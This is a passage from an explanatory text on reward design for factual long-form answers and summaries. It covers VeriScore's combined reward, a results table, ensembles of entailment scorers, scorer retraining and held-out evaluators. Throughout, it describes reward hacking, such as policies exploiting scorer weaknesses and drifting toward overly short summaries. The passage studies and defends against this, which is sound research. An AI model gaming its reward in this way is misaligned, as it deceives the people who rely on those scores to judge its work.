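The same design problem arises when a model writes long answers from its own knowledge. The scorer in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, called VeriScore, checks each claim against web search results. In an early experiment, a model correctly identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listed many true facts about immigration law. The researchers' full reward adds two terms to the precision reward described earlier:

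$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

As before, *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table shows the results for different weights, averaged over six sets of questions.

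| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred over the base model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
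| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In the last row, a gain in one reward outweighs losses in the others. Compared with the version that rewards only precision and relevance, the answers contain about 15 more supported claims, which add roughly 0.041 to the total reward through the detail term. The lower preference rate subtracts only about 0.009 and the lower precision about 0.011, so the total rises even though the judge prefers the answers less often. These are rough estimates from averages. The judge in the table is also GPT-4o, whereas a small Llama model supplied *W* during training.

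The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance and set the detail weight to zero. Its answers still contained 23% more supported claims than the base model's. A model trained on preference pairs reached nearly the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, even though the researchers had matched the lengths of the answers in each training pair.

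Checking claims during training takes a lot of time and hardware. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the scorer alone. They had no human ratings.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another mixture of rewards for long answers. It adds a model of human preferences to maintain readability, a reward for correct formatting, and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty discourages padding, but if it is too strong, it will favour the overly short answers that a detail reward is meant to prevent.

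### Stronger and more varied scorers

None of these additions fixes a scorer that accepts false statements. One remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines several scorers in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose four scorers give a summary 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.1. The average is 0.74, and subtracting the standard deviation to penalize disagreement leaves 0.42. The median is still 0.9 because it ignores the low score, which helps only if the low score is wrong.

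Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of scorers on several tasks, including Roit and colleagues' XSum task. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as an entailment classifier. Classifiers of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples. Across the tasks, however, scores differed much more on outputs that one of the scorers had selected, especially when the scorers came from different pretraining runs.

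Ensembles of five scorers reduced reward hacking compared with single scorers. Ensembles whose scorers differed in pretraining worked better than those whose scorers differed only in fine-tuning, but they are far more expensive to build. Neither kind eliminated the problem, and models trained for factuality still came to write summaries that were too short because all the scorers favoured short ones. Combining different types of scorer may help more, and the paired scorers of Ye and colleagues are a step in that direction.

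Another remedy is to retrain the scorer on the policy's current outputs. For the RLHF system that Roit and colleagues used for comparison, developers repeatedly collected human preference judgements of the current policy's summaries and updated the reward model. The faithfulness systems described here kept their entailment classifiers fixed. Chen, Zhang and Cai came closest to retraining. They checked every 200 steps whether the classifier's probabilities had drifted and rescaled them if necessary, but rescaling doesn't help the classifier recognize new errors. The FactCC experiment with edited examples shows that extra training can correct a known weakness. There appears to be no test of whether repeating this during training would keep a summarizer from exploiting new weaknesses. Repeated retraining would also require people to label new outputs at each round, which would remove one of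 the main advantages of an off-the-shelf classifier.

Evaluating with a scorer not used in training takes fewer resources and is much more common. Roit and colleagues used Q², Dixit and colleagues used DAE, and the *MedAgent-R1* experiments used GPT-5.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a further check. This can reveal reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if the second scorer makes different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 model, but it had learned from the same data as the training scorers, so they added a separate judge, PaLM 2. The second scorer also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose among many training runs, because they will then favour runs that happen to exploit its mistakes too.
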